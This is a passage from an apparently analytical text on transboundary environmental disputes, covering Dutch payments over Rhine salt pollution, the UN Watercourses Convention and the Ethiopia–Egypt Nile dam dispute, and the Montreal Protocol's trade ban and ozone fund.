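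The readings fell to 140 in 2002 and 111 in 2007. Dieperink attributes most of the reduction to less chloride from other potash mines, coal mines and soda works, and to milder winters, when towns put less salt on their roads. He thinks the agreement not to increase discharges may have contributed. The political scientist Thomas Bernauer, who studied how the countries financed the scheme, found that the agreement had done little to change French behaviour. The last Alsatian mine had closed by 2004.

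The Dutch had paid in advance each year for much more storage than France carried out, and the two countries disagreed about how much France should return. The protocol priced storage at 61.5 francs a tonne. France said its real cost had been about 167.5 francs a tonne because it had stored so little. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Rhine Chlorides Arbitration concerning the Auditing of Accounts (The Netherlands/France)*, a tribunal decided in 2004 that the fixed price applied. France repaid about €18 million, including interest. The protocol's price per tonne protected the Dutch much better than the lump sum they had paid in the 1970s.

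### Should a victim pay the polluter?

Many people in the Netherlands thought it unjust to pay the mines' costs. The growers and waterworks had done nothing wrong, and a company that sells fertiliser would ordinarily include the cost of handling its waste in the price. Payment may also invite extortion, since a source state that expects money may exaggerate its costs, delay work it would otherwise have done, or threaten new pollution.

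The convention limited France's ability to add salt and then charge for removing it, because it forbade the parties to increase their chloride discharges unless they offset the increase or had imperative reasons. Exaggerated costs and delay were harder to prevent. The price rose from 100 million francs for the whole cut in 1972 to 132 million for a third of it in 1976, and then to 816 million for temporary storage. There is no clear evidence that France inflated these figures, and it had to pay 30 per cent of the cost itself, but this history is also consistent with France having learned that its neighbours would pay.

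Defenders of the payments could argue that the Dutch had no better option. Moral appeals had failed for forty years, and the outcome of an international court case was uncertain. The Dutch foreign ministry looked for something else to trade, for instance in European farm policy talks, but found that it was usually on the same side as France. Refusing to pay would have upheld the principle but left the salt in the river. Dieperink also argues that by accepting money, France accepted some responsibility for finding a solution.

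Other downstream states have also used side payments. Dieperink cites a study by Shlomi Dinar in which they did so in 22 of 27 treaties on one-way pollution, though the count leaves out disputes that never ended in a treaty.

The reply was stronger in 1972 than in 1988. By 1988 Dutch courts had held the mines liable for damage, so the government could turn down a bad offer knowing that growers and waterworks could still seek money from the mines in court. The package it accepted in 1991 cost at most 500 million francs, a fifth of it for works in the Netherlands, compared with 816 million for the French plan. When France proposed to spend the unused Dutch money on storing more salt after 1998, the Dutch ministries of finance, foreign affairs and the environment asked for it back because they did not want to keep violating the polluter-pays principle.

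## Upstream states, the UN Watercourses Convention and the Nile dam

The Rhine dispute was mainly about who should pay to keep salt out of the river. When countries compete for the water itself, they may not agree which of them is doing the harm. An upstream country that builds a dam may take water that farmers downstream have used for generations. If it leaves the river alone, it gives up water that its own people need. Governments spent almost three decades writing general rules on this at the United Nations, and Egypt and Ethiopia are still arguing about it in their dispute over Africa's largest hydroelectric dam.

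### Equitable use and significant harm

In 1970 the UN General Assembly asked the International Law Commission to study the law on shared rivers. The commission finished its draft in 1994, and governments negotiated the final text in five weeks of meetings in October 1996 and the spring of 1997. The *UN Convention on the Law of the Non-navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997), usually called the Watercourses Convention, covers rivers that cross or form borders, along with the lakes and groundwater connected to them. As a framework convention, it lets countries adapt its rules in separate treaties about particular rivers.

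Articles 5 and 7 of the UN Watercourses Convention can conflict. Article 5 requires each state to use a shared river "in an equitable and reasonable manner", while Article 7 requires it to take "all appropriate measures" to avoid causing significant harm to other countries on the river. Article 6 lists factors for judging whether a use is equitable and reasonable, including each country's social and economic needs, the population that depends on the river, existing and potential uses, and the alternatives available. None of these factors has a fixed weight.

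*Downstream riparians can also harm upstream riparians* (Salman, 2010) explains that upstream states generally prefer Article 5, on equitable use, and downstream states prefer Article 7, the no-harm rule. ("Riparians" are countries along a river.) This is partly because upstream countries are often mountainous and downstream countries flat, so downstream countries have usually irrigated more land and done so earlier. A strict no-harm rule protects their existing uses, while equitable use gives countries that develop the river later a claim to a share of the water.

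Suppose two countries share a river that carries 100 units of water a year, and a fair division would give each of them 50. The downstream country already uses 90. The upstream country then builds an irrigation scheme that takes 30, which leaves 70 for its neighbour, 20 less than before. If the no-harm rule takes priority, the upstream country may take only the 10 units that the downstream country doesn't already use, because taking more would harm its neighbour. If equitable use takes priority, it may take all 30 and could later take another 20, because its fair share is 50.

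### How the negotiators joined the two articles

By the spring of 1997 nobody expected either article to be dropped, and delegations were arguing over the wording that would connect them. Tanzi, a member of the Italian delegation, traces the changes in *The completion of the preparatory work for the UN Convention* (1997). Austria, Canada, Portugal, Switzerland and Venezuela had proposed that a state whose use of a river causes significant harm should take measures "consistent with" Articles 5 and 6 to reduce that harm. Downstream delegations objected that a state might then owe its neighbour nothing as long as its use was equitable.

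Two days before the session ended, the Japanese chairman, Chusei Yamada, presented the three articles as a single package. He changed "consistent with" to "taking into account". This time most upstream delegations objected, because the new words might allow other considerations to outweigh equitable use. The negotiators settled on "having due regard for". Tanzi considered this a compromise over terminology rather than substance.

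Under Article 7 of the final text, a state must first try to prevent significant harm. If its use of the watercourse causes such harm anyway, and the affected state has not agreed to that use, it must consult the affected state and take appropriate measures to eliminate or mitigate the harm, "having due regard for" Articles 5 and 6. Where appropriate, the two must also discuss compensation, but the article does not require either to pay it.

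The two sides accepted the phrase because they read it differently. The Swiss lawyer Lucius Caflisch, who took part in the negotiations, reported that some downstream states thought it neutral enough not to subordinate the no-harm rule, while some upstream states thought it did subordinate the rule.

Most specialists have since sided with the upstream reading, according to Salman, who shares it. He points out that Article 7 itself is written on the assumption that some harm will occur, and that it provides for possible compensation. He also cites the International Court of Justice's September 1997 decision in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. The court referred to each country's "basic right" to an equitable share and, by his account, did not mention the duty not to cause harm.

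McCaffrey, who was one of the International Law Commission's rapporteurs on the subject, offers a milder interpretation in his 2008 introductory note, *Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses*. He sees the articles as complementary. A complaint of harm opens negotiations aimed at a solution that is equitable for both countries. On either reading, a downstream state cannot stop an upstream project just by proving that it will lose water.

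The no-harm rule may still help a downstream state more than this suggests. Tanzi argues that once a state proves significant harm, the other state has to prove that it took proper care. This would remove much of the difficulty victim states face under the ordinary due diligence standard. But the treaty's text does not reverse the burden of proof. Tanzi relies on the commission's explanation of its earlier draft, so an upstream government could easily dispute the point.

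### The vote of 21 May 1997

The chairman's package passed in the negotiating committee on 4 April by 38 votes to 4, with 22 abstentions. China, France, Turkey and Tanzania voted against it, and China's delegate called voting "a dangerous departure" from the committee's traditions, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the first part of the 62nd meeting* (1997). Because the committee decided by vote, neither China nor Turkey could block the text alone.

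The General Assembly adopted the convention on 21 May by 103 votes to 3, with 27 abstentions, according to that day's United Nations press release. Turkey, China and Burundi voted against. Tanzi gives the result as 106 to 3, with 26 abstentions, probably because some delegations corrected their votes afterwards, as several had done in April. Tanzi's totals would result if one country that had abstained and two that had been absent later asked to be recorded as voting in favour.

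Turkey had asked for the vote. Its delegate, Hüseyin Çelem, set out his government's reasons in the United Nations' *99th plenary meeting* (1997). He said that a framework convention should contain only general principles, but this one had compulsory rules on settling disputes and detailed procedures for new projects. He also objected that it did not mention states' sovereignty over the parts of a river in their territory, and did not put equitable use clearly above the duty not to cause harm. He said that Turkey would not sign the convention and that it would have no legal effect for Turkey.

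China's delegate, Gao Feng, made similar objections. He told the Assembly that a state had "indisputable sovereignty" over a watercourse flowing through its territory, that the text favoured downstream states, and that countries should settle disputes by negotiation. Neither China nor Turkey went as far as the Harmon doctrine, which holds that an upstream state can do whatever it likes. Turkey accepted equitable use as a basic principle. Burundi's delegate did not speak.

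Ethiopia abstained. Its delegate, Berhanemeskel Nega, said the convention was "tilted towards lower riparian States" and put a heavy burden on upstream ones. He did not vote against it because he hoped it might encourage negotiations on equitable use.

The burden he and Çelem had in mind was the procedure for planned projects. A state planning a project that may significantly harm its neighbours must tell them and share its technical data. The neighbours have six months to reply, and can have another six if the evaluation is especially difficult. Meanwhile the project cannot go ahead without their consent, a requirement Çelem called "tantamount to a veto right". If they object, they can ask for another six-month pause to negotiate.

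The procedure gives neighbouring states a temporary veto. Even if they use every extension, the pauses add up to eighteen months, and the state planning the project can skip them if public health or safety makes it extremely urgent. Çelem also complained that the procedure created an inequality between two categories of state. Formally, it applies equally to every state on the river, and the treaty never uses the words "upstream" and "downstream", but an upstream dam is much more likely than a downstream one to trigger it.

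### Votes that geography does not explain

The three states that voted against the convention and many of those that abstained were mainly upstream, but Egypt and Pakistan, both far downstream, also abstained. The International Water Law Project's *Archive for the ‘UN Watercourses Convention’ Category* attributes the downstream abstentions to a fear that the text put the no-harm rule below equitable use. Upstream and downstream governments could therefore both withhold support because each believed that the convention favoured the other.

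Pakistan's explanation partly supports this. Its delegate objected that countries would disagree about which harm was "significant", and he wanted an outside body with the power to decide. The convention lets a party insist on a fact-finding commission, whose findings are not binding. Pakistan found this too weak, while India, which is upstream of Pakistan, found it too strong and also abstained.

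Egypt was more concerned about its existing treaties. Its delegate, Lamia Mekhemar, told the Assembly that the convention should not affect regional or bilateral agreements and that countries should take "customary uses" into account. Article 3 largely gave Egypt what it wanted, since it leaves earlier treaties in force and says only that their parties "may, where necessary, consider" bringing them into line with the convention. Ethiopia had voted against Article 3 in April because it wanted states to review any older agreement that conflicted with the new principles.

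Some upstream states voted in favour, including Nepal, which lies above India, as did Sudan, Egypt's partner in the most important Nile agreement. France abstained and called the text imbalanced between upstream and downstream states, but later joined the convention (Eckstein 2015, *Ratification of the UN Watercourses Convention*). A country's place on a river predicts its complaints reasonably well but its vote less well, because most governments also have old treaties to protect, and some are upstream on one river and downstream on another.

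### Seventeen years to enter into force

The convention needed 35 ratifications to enter into force. China, with support from Egypt and Turkey, had asked for 60, arguing that the treaty would be very hard to apply without a balance between countries at the source of rivers and those at the mouth. Only 19 states had joined by July 2010, and the convention did not take effect until 17 August 2014.

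In 2016, *The Watercourses Convention, Hydro-hegemony and Transboundary Water Issues* counted 36 parties to the United Nations' *Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses*, most of them downstream states. An index entry for the treaty listed 42 parties in June 2026, fewer than half the number of countries that voted for it.

Salman blames the slow progress largely on the two groups' belief that the convention was biased against them. The UN Watercourses Convention website, which experts set up to promote the treaty, gives other reasons. No government took the lead in seeking ratifications, island states had no shared rivers, and a 2007 survey of West African countries found that few water ministries knew the convention well. These reasons fit the many states that voted yes and then did nothing better than they fit Turkey and China, which had stated their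 objections in detail.

A state outside the convention may still owe some of the same duties under customary law. McCaffrey writes that lawyers widely regard equitable use, the prevention of significant harm and prior notice of new projects as custom. But Turkey denied that the procedure for planned projects had any basis in custom. A downstream state can therefore demand notice from a neighbour that never joined, but it may have to argue that the duty exists before the two can discuss the dam.

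### The Nile agreements

The Nile flows through much wetter countries before it reaches Egypt, which gets more than 98 per cent of its renewable water from the river. Most of that water comes down the Blue Nile, which rises in Ethiopia. But Egypt was the stronger country on the river for most of the twentieth century. It had dams at Aswan in the early 1900s and built a far larger one there in the 1960s, decades before Ethiopia could afford anything similar.

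Egypt also had treaties. In 1929 it exchanged notes with Britain, which then controlled Sudan and several territories around the lakes that feed the White Nile. Britain promised that nobody would build works there that reduced Egypt's water without Egypt's agreement. The notes did not cover Ethiopia, which was not under British rule.

In 1959 Egypt and Sudan, by then independent, divided the Nile's water between themselves. The agreement gives Egypt 55.5 billion cubic metres a year and Sudan 18.5 billion, according to The Rio Times' *Egypt and Sudan Press Ethiopia on Nile Dam* (2026), and gives Ethiopia none. Ethiopia had protested against the negotiations and the Aswan High Dam, and it still argues that two downstream countries cannot decide what an upstream country may use.

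Ethiopia has the stronger argument, since it never consented to the 1959 agreement. But besides creating legal rights between Egypt and Sudan, the agreement gave each country a volume of water to plan around, and their farms and cities came to depend on that water. Even if Egypt cannot enforce the agreement against Ethiopia, it can point to this dependence, which is one of the factors in Article 6 of the Convention.

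### The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam

Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile in 2011 and inaugurated it in September 2025. The dam can generate about 5,150 megawatts, according to allAfrica's *Long After Ethiopia Completes GERD, Egypt, Sudan Invoke Nile Water Rights*. It cost about $5 billion, and the government expects it to double the country's electricity output. Its reservoir holds about 74 billion cubic metres, as much as Egypt's and Sudan's combined annual shares of Nile water.

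Ethiopia says it paid for the dam from domestic sources. This gave it more freedom than a World Bank loan would have. The Bank's policy is to notify every other country on the river about a project and review any objections before it lends. It can still lend if a neighbour objects, but Egypt and Sudan would have had a formal chance to delay the work.

Ethiopia built the dam and filled the reservoir without a binding agreement on how to operate it. The three governments signed a declaration of principles in 2015, but talks in Washington ended without a settlement in 2020. In Egypt's account, given by its water minister, Hani Sewilam, and reported in Arabic in Elbalad News' *الري* (2026), all three countries had approved a balanced text in Washington and Ethiopia then avoided signing it.

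Unlike irrigation, a hydroelectric dam loses water only to evaporation. The rest continues downstream through the turbines, and Ethiopia earns nothing from water it never releases. In most years its interests are therefore fairly close to Egypt's, and Ethiopia also says that a steadier flow will reduce flooding in Sudan. Ethiopia's and Egypt's interests diverge in a long drought, when Ethiopia may want to hold water back to keep the turbines running, and again afterwards, when it refills the reservoir.

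Suppose a drought has lowered the reservoir by 20 billion cubic metres. If Ethiopia replaced that water in one year, it would withhold more than a quarter of what Egypt and Sudan claim annually, but over five years it would withhold 4 billion cubic metres a year, or about 5 per cent. A rule on the speed of refilling could therefore prevent most of the harm without reducing the size of the dam.

Africanews' *Egypt and Sudan welcome US offer to resume mediation* (2026) lists three unresolved questions: how Ethiopia will refill the reservoir, how much water it will release in a drought, and how the countries will settle later disagreements. Egypt and Sudan want a legally binding agreement, but Ethiopia will accept only guidelines. Sudan also wants assurance that refilling will not disrupt its own dams.

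Ethiopia may intend to release plenty of water in dry years and still have reasons not to guarantee it. With a guarantee, it would bear the risk if conditions turned out worse than expected. Britain faced the same risk when it declined to promise a sulphur cut that it later achieved. Egypt might also treat a guaranteed volume as an admission that the 1959 shares were valid. The United States had a similar worry about Mexico in 1906, so it promised a fixed delivery while stating that it conceded no legal claim. A similar clause could help on the Nile, though it would not remove the risk from drought.

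### Where the talks stand in late 2026

On 16 January 2026 President Donald Trump wrote to Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, offering to mediate the dam dispute again. Under the terms he suggested, quoted in allAfrica's *Trump puts GERD at 'top' of his 'agenda'*, Egypt and Sudan would get predictable water releases during droughts, and Ethiopia would generate large amounts of electricity and give or sell some of it to them. Egypt and Sudan welcomed the offer.

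Electricity sales would give Ethiopia a reward for a commitment that otherwise benefits only its neighbours. The downstream country would buy electricity from the upstream one instead of simply paying it cash, as happened on the Rhine. Egypt has shown limited interest in this kind of bargain. Sewilam said the basin's countries could build a shared electricity grid, but that nobody should use the need for power as an excuse to build dams. He also said Egypt had decided not to continue negotiating over the Ethiopian dam.

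The governments repeated their positions in the autumn. On 25 October, El-Sisi told a conference in Cairo that anyone who expected Egypt to accept a "fait accompli" was making "a losing wager", according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Calls for Hydro-Diplomacy On Shared Rivers*. The next day, Ethiopia's water ministry called for regional cooperation and better sharing of information but did not offer a binding agreement.

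On 2 November the foreign and water ministers of Egypt and Sudan met in Cairo and said in a joint statement that Ethiopia's management of the dam was a constant threat. They insisted on their full rights under the 1959 agreement and called on Ethiopia to respect the principles of no harm, prior notice, consultation and consensus. Ethiopia defends the dam by citing equitable and reasonable use, the principle in Article 5 of the Convention. Almost thirty years after negotiators joined that principle with the no-harm rule in Article 7, each side still appeals to the one it prefers.

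Egypt and Sudan also insisted that the dispute concerned only the three countries of the eastern Nile, as ABC Color's *Egipto y Sudán rechazan las medidas unilaterales de Etiopía sobre el Nilo* (2026) reports. Limiting the talks to these countries makes sense as a bargaining tactic, because two of the three are downstream of the dam. Most of the other countries in the Nile basin are upstream states that may want to build their own dams, so they would have reason to side with Ethiopia.

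### Can a downstream state harm an upstream one?

Salman argues that downstream countries can also harm upstream ones, even though the water flows the other way. When a downstream country builds canals and farms that depend on a river, it can later claim a right to the water they use. An upstream country that wants to develop then finds that its neighbour has already claimed the water it needs. Salman calls this "foreclosure of future uses".

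The idea is older than the convention. In 1961 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, wrote to Pakistan's president about the Ganges, which flows from India into what was then East Pakistan. He rejected the suggestion that a downstream state could start projects as it pleased while an upstream state could not. He warned that the downstream state would create historic rights and "go on inflating them at its discretion". Nehru was defending India's interests as the upstream country, but his argument applies to any river that crosses a border.

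Ethiopia used the same argument against Egypt. On 20 March 1997, four days before the final round of negotiations on the convention began, it sent Egypt a note about the Toshka project, which would take Nile water to irrigate the desert. Ethiopia complained that Egypt had neither consulted nor warned it, and said it would not let "a fait accompli such as the Toshka project" affect its share of the river. Twenty-nine years later, El-Sisi also used the phrase "fait accompli" about Ethiopia's dam.

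The World Bank has tried to apply this idea. In the 1980s it considered financing the Baardhere Dam on the Juba River in Somalia, downstream of Ethiopia. It notified Ethiopia in 1986 under its policy. Ethiopia replied that the project ignored its own plans for irrigation and hydropower and would take away its rights to the water. Ethiopia proposed negotiations, but Somalia refused.

The Bank appointed two engineers and a water lawyer to review the objection. In 1989 they found that the project could not physically harm Ethiopia, because the dam and its reservoir lay entirely downstream. They acknowledged that Somalia might gain rights over time to Ethiopia's disadvantage, but on the limited data available they accepted the Bank's view that the project would not cause Ethiopia appreciable harm. Salman takes this to mean that Somalia would still have been within its fair share. The Bank soon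 suspended the project as security in Somalia collapsed, so nobody learned how Ethiopia would have responded.

The case supports Salman's claim that an upstream state has an interest that warrants consultation. It is weaker evidence that downstream projects often cause serious harm, since the experts found none here. His legal argument is also hard to reconcile with his warning about foreclosure. If equitable use comes first, as he believes, existing use is only one factor among several. A downstream country then cannot gain a right to the water just by using it first, so the law would prevent the foreclosure.

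In practice, existing use counts for more than this. A tribunal or mediator would find it hard to cut off water from millions of people to supply a scheme that had not been built. Lenders may also avoid projects that threaten a neighbour's farms. The downstream country therefore gains an advantage by using the water, even if it gains no legal title to it.

Under Salman's argument, which state is the "source" and which is the "victim" depends on the starting point. In the example of two countries sharing 100 units of water, the upstream canal cuts the downstream country's use from 90 units to 70, so the upstream state is the source if harm is measured from present use. But if the downstream state insists on keeping all 90, the upstream state can use only 10 of its fair share of 50. It is then the victim, because it loses 40 units relative to a fair division. On the Nile, Egypt measures from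 its present use, while Ethiopia measures from a fair share that nobody has defined.

Pollution cases are less ambiguous. Norway's lakes did not use up anything Britain might later need, and nobody thought France was entitled to a fixed share of the Netherlands' salty water. When water is scarce, anyone who calls one country the source is already taking a side on how much of the river belongs to it.

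### Building first

Egypt and Ethiopia have both gained from building on the Nile before reaching an agreement. Egypt's dams and canals established water uses that its neighbours then had to take into account. Ethiopia's dam changed what happens if negotiations fail. Before 2011, the Blue Nile flowed freely through Ethiopia without a deal, which suited Egypt. Now, without a deal, Ethiopia operates the dam as it sees fit, so Egypt has more reason to want one and Ethiopia has less.

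Construction also made threats less useful. Before it began, Egypt might have hoped that the risk of conflict would deter Ethiopia. But breaching the dam when its reservoir is full could flood Sudan, with which Egypt has a defence agreement, so a threat to attack it is hard to believe. A strong downstream state may find it easier to deter a project than to reverse one.

Even a court ruling may leave the builder in a better position. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on a joint project with Czechoslovakia on the Danube because of environmental fears. Czechoslovakia then built its own version and diverted much of the river into its territory. The International Court of Justice held that Hungary had no right to abandon the work and that Czechoslovakia, and later Slovakia, had no right to operate the diversion alone. It told Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate "in the light of the prevailing situation",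 which by then included a working dam.

The Watercourses Convention is meant to reduce the upstream state's advantage by requiring states to give notice before they build. The project may then have to pause for up to eighteen months, which gives neighbours time to study it and make their case. But a determined government can wait that long, and the pause would have been short compared with the fourteen years Ethiopia took to complete the Nile dam.

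Egypt's foreign minister, Badr Abdelatty, has said that Egypt will not recognise any more dams on the Nile without a prior legal agreement, according to The Media Line's *Egypt Warns Nile Cooperation Has Limits as GERD Dispute Flares*. Refusing recognition would not stop construction, but it might deter foreign lenders who want to stay out of the dispute.

Egypt has also tried to reduce its need for the river's water. Sewilam says the country reuses 23.2 billion cubic metres of treated water a year and is lining canals to reduce leaks, partly to limit the effects of upstream countries' actions. Dutch growers similarly switched to rainwater. Saving water reduces what Egypt would lose in a drought and makes it easier for Egypt to refuse a poor agreement.

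## The United States and the ozone treaty: a source state that wanted rules

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, do the same damage to the ozone layer whichever country emits them, as an OECD study notes, so the emitting country also harms itself, whereas an upstream country hardly feels the water shortage it causes downstream. In the mid-1970s the United States accounted for almost half the world's CFC use. A decade later its negotiators were asking other countries to give up nearly all of these chemicals, while Britain and France resisted.

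### The aerosol ban

CFCs are stable, non-toxic and non-flammable. Manufacturers first used them in refrigerators, then in air conditioners, insulating foam and, above all, spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, break down and release chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many molecules of ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it can cause skin cancer and cataracts.

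American consumers reacted before their government did. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) reports that they cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. They had little to lose by giving up spray cans, and skin cancer was easy to imagine. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in most aerosols.

DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market because of the ban. The ban left them with too many factories, and CFC prices barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade. Their European competitors went on selling CFCs for spray cans.

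In 1983 the US government began asking other countries to ban CFCs in aerosols too. Americans had already paid for their own ban, so a treaty that copied it would have protected them at almost no extra cost. The low cost explains the American position in 1983 well, but not its position in 1987, when the government also wanted cuts in CFC uses that Americans had not yet given up.

### Why Britain and France resisted

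The European Community opposed both demands. Its main CFC producers included Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France, and CFC exports earned Britain a good deal of foreign currency. Unlike DuPont, these companies still had an aerosol market to lose. The European public was also less worried about ozone than the American public.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told the US Senate that European governments worked closely with these companies. He recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005) that executives often sat on official delegations. His team came across a Community negotiating instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead.

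In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. The British government stopped funding their mission that year, and the American chemical manufacturers' association paid for it instead. Benedick says the British decision was political, but he was Britain's opponent in the talks and may be biased about its motives.

European officials had some reason to doubt the science. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the latitudes where most people live, and most scientists considered the Antarctic "hole" an anomaly that might have natural causes. American officials had the same evidence but wanted to act before it was complete. As with sulphur, the doubts were reasonable, but the governments that stressed them most had industries to protect.

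### DuPont's change of position

DuPont spent a decade opposing further controls. It called for more research and helped organise a lobby group of CFC producers and users. In the early 1980s, DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes when official estimates of the likely ozone loss fell.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began to reassess ozone depletion, and they concluded that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. That September, DuPont announced that it supported an international agreement to limit emissions. It said substitutes could be sold in large quantities in about five years if the market or regulators provided the necessary incentives.

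DuPont had commercial reasons too. Its two main CFCs were no longer very profitable, while the substitutes were likely to sell for five to ten times as much. The substitutes were also difficult to make and required hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so DuPont would face only a few large competitors. But customers would not pay these prices while they could still buy cheap CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs before it could sell the substitutes.

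DuPont also expected stricter rules at home. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. An American law would again have restricted DuPont but not ICI or Atochem, whereas a treaty would restrict all three. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the company preferred a weaker international agreement to a faster phase-out at home.

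Others have suggested that DuPont wanted to replace CFCs because its patents had expired. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), made this argument about the chemical industry in 1990, according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study of the company. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not influenced the decision. The higher prices and the threat of domestic regulation are enough to explain the decision.

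The US government had started asking for a treaty, over the industry's objections, three years before DuPont changed its position, so DuPont's change does not explain why the government wanted one. In 1986 the company supported only a limit on emissions, not a reduction. A company that asks for regulation, as some AI developers have since done, may want less of it than its government does. DuPont's change did remove a powerful opponent. When some officials tried to weaken the American position in 1987, the industry stayed out of the dispute.

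In March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether. Three senators had recently reminded the company of its 1974 promise to stop if the chemicals proved harmful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. DuPont's managers said only the science had persuaded them. The new findings probably affected the timing, but the company had been moving towards substitutes since 1986.

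### What the United States stood to gain

Formal negotiations began in December 1986 and divided the Reagan administration. The EPA wanted large cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, while the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews regulations for the president, was sceptical. Some opponents suggested that Americans could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan for an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least half and the eventual near-elimination of these chemicals.

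Reagan decided in favour of strong controls. In his testimony, Benedick attributes the decision to the ridicule that followed the remark about hats. In his earlier book, which Sunstein quotes, he calls a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers "a major break". The study found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. Both may have mattered, since the ridicule weakened the opponents and the study gave Reagan an economic reason to overrule them.

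The EPA made its own estimates of the costs and benefits to the United States alone, which the economist Scott Barrett tabulated and Sunstein reprints. They are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | United States makes the cuts alone | All parties carry out the Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 1,352 | 3,554 |

By these figures, the United States would have gained about 65 times its costs by acting alone. Other countries' cuts were worth another $2.2 trillion to it and added nothing to its costs. That would make it a pusher on the pusher–dragger grid, although the researchers who tested the grid classed the United States as an intermediate.

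The United States would mostly have delayed the damage by acting alone. The EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 15.7 per cent by 2050 without controls, by 10.4 per cent if only the United States acted, and by 1.9 per cent under the treaty. By 2100 it expected losses of 50 per cent, 49 per cent and 1.2 per cent. American controls alone would make little difference by then because other countries, especially developing ones, would be releasing most of the gases.

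The benefits are much less certain than the costs. They depend on a forecast that more than five million Americans would die of skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and on a method that gives considerable weight to lives saved in the distant future. Sunstein acknowledges that the EPA may have wanted the treaty to look worthwhile. But even if the agency overstated the benefits fiftyfold, the United States would still have gained by acting alone.

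Its strong interest in cutting CFCs made it harder for the United States to bargain by reciprocity. It could not credibly threaten to keep using CFCs if Europe refused to cut them, because carrying out the threat would have hurt the United States too. The members of the 30 per cent club had the same problem with Britain over sulphur.

### The Montreal Protocol and its trade ban

More than sixty countries met in Montreal in September 1987. The United States had proposed cutting CFCs by 95 per cent and the European Community had proposed a freeze. Negotiators agreed to halve CFCs by 1998. The treaty entered into force on 1 January 1989, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024).

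The negotiators also penalized countries that stayed outside the treaty by restricting trade with them. The original text in UNEP's *Article 4* gave members one year from the treaty's entry into force to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. Within three years, members were to list products containing these chemicals, and then ban imports of those products from non-members too. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could no longer export the chemicals to non-members.

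Suppose a country saves 10 by staying out of the treaty and using cheap CFCs. It also earns 16 by selling refrigerators that contain CFCs to eight other countries, 2 from each. If four of the eight join and close their markets to outsiders, it loses 8 in sales and is still better off outside. If six join, it loses 12 and would do better to join. Once it joins, it closes its own market to the remaining outsiders, which gives them more reason to follow.

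Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes this as a tipping point that "all but forced" the remaining countries to join. The ban was also a more credible threat than most sanctions because it protected the members' own manufacturers from cheaper competitors, which gave governments a reason to enforce it. DuPont had wanted as many countries as possible to join because it feared that rivals would move production to countries outside the treaty.

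However, the ban worked only if enough large markets first joined for other reasons. The health benefits gave the United States a reason to join, and European producers increasingly had substitutes to sell. By 1990 ICI saw a commercial opportunity in these substitutes, and the European Community, which had resisted a 50 per cent cut three years earlier, was asking for a complete phase-out by 2000.

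### The developing countries and the ozone fund

Poorer countries used few CFCs, but their use was growing. If they stayed out of the treaty, they could eventually undo much of what the richer countries achieved. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90 per cent of its CFCs. An Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Sunstein adds that many of these countries had less to gain from a treaty because skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin.

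The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra time to cut their use of CFCs. They could increase it up to a set level for ten years and then had another ten to halve it. This was not enough for most of them, and by June 1990 only 31 of more than 100 had signed.

That month the members met in London and agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. Under the London Amendments, they also created a fund, initially of about $400 million, to pay developing countries' costs of switching to other chemicals. Developing countries had also asked for access to the new technology. The richer countries promised to help but refused to make companies license it, which protected DuPont and its competitors. About fifty more developing countries joined the treaty within three years.

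The timing suggests that money persuaded developing countries to join. The trade ban had been in the treaty since 1987, and from 1 January 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members. Most developing countries had still not joined six months later, but many did once the fund existed. The fund also addressed their main complaint, that they would have to pay for a problem they had not caused.

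But some of the strongest trade measures had not yet taken effect in June 1990. Members had until the end of 1991 to finish the list of banned products, and the bans would come after that. The decision to phase out CFCs also meant that any country still using them would soon have fewer suppliers. If trade had been the main reason to join, many countries might still have waited until the early 1990s.

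The $400 million, shared among more than 100 countries, came to less than $4 million each. This was probably too little to persuade countries with large industries, although most developing countries used few CFCs and so had little to replace. Most likely, the ban and the fund worked together. The ban made it more expensive to stay out, so less money was needed to make joining worthwhile. Large countries with their own CFC factories and domestic customers had less to fear from the ban, so the money probably mattered more to them.

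The fund was a bargain for the richer countries. By the EPA's estimates, the cuts made by all other countries were worth $2.2 trillion to the United States alone, more than 5,000 times the fund's initial budget. The Dutch got far less for the money they spent on the Rhine.

### Few producers, available substitutes and harm at home

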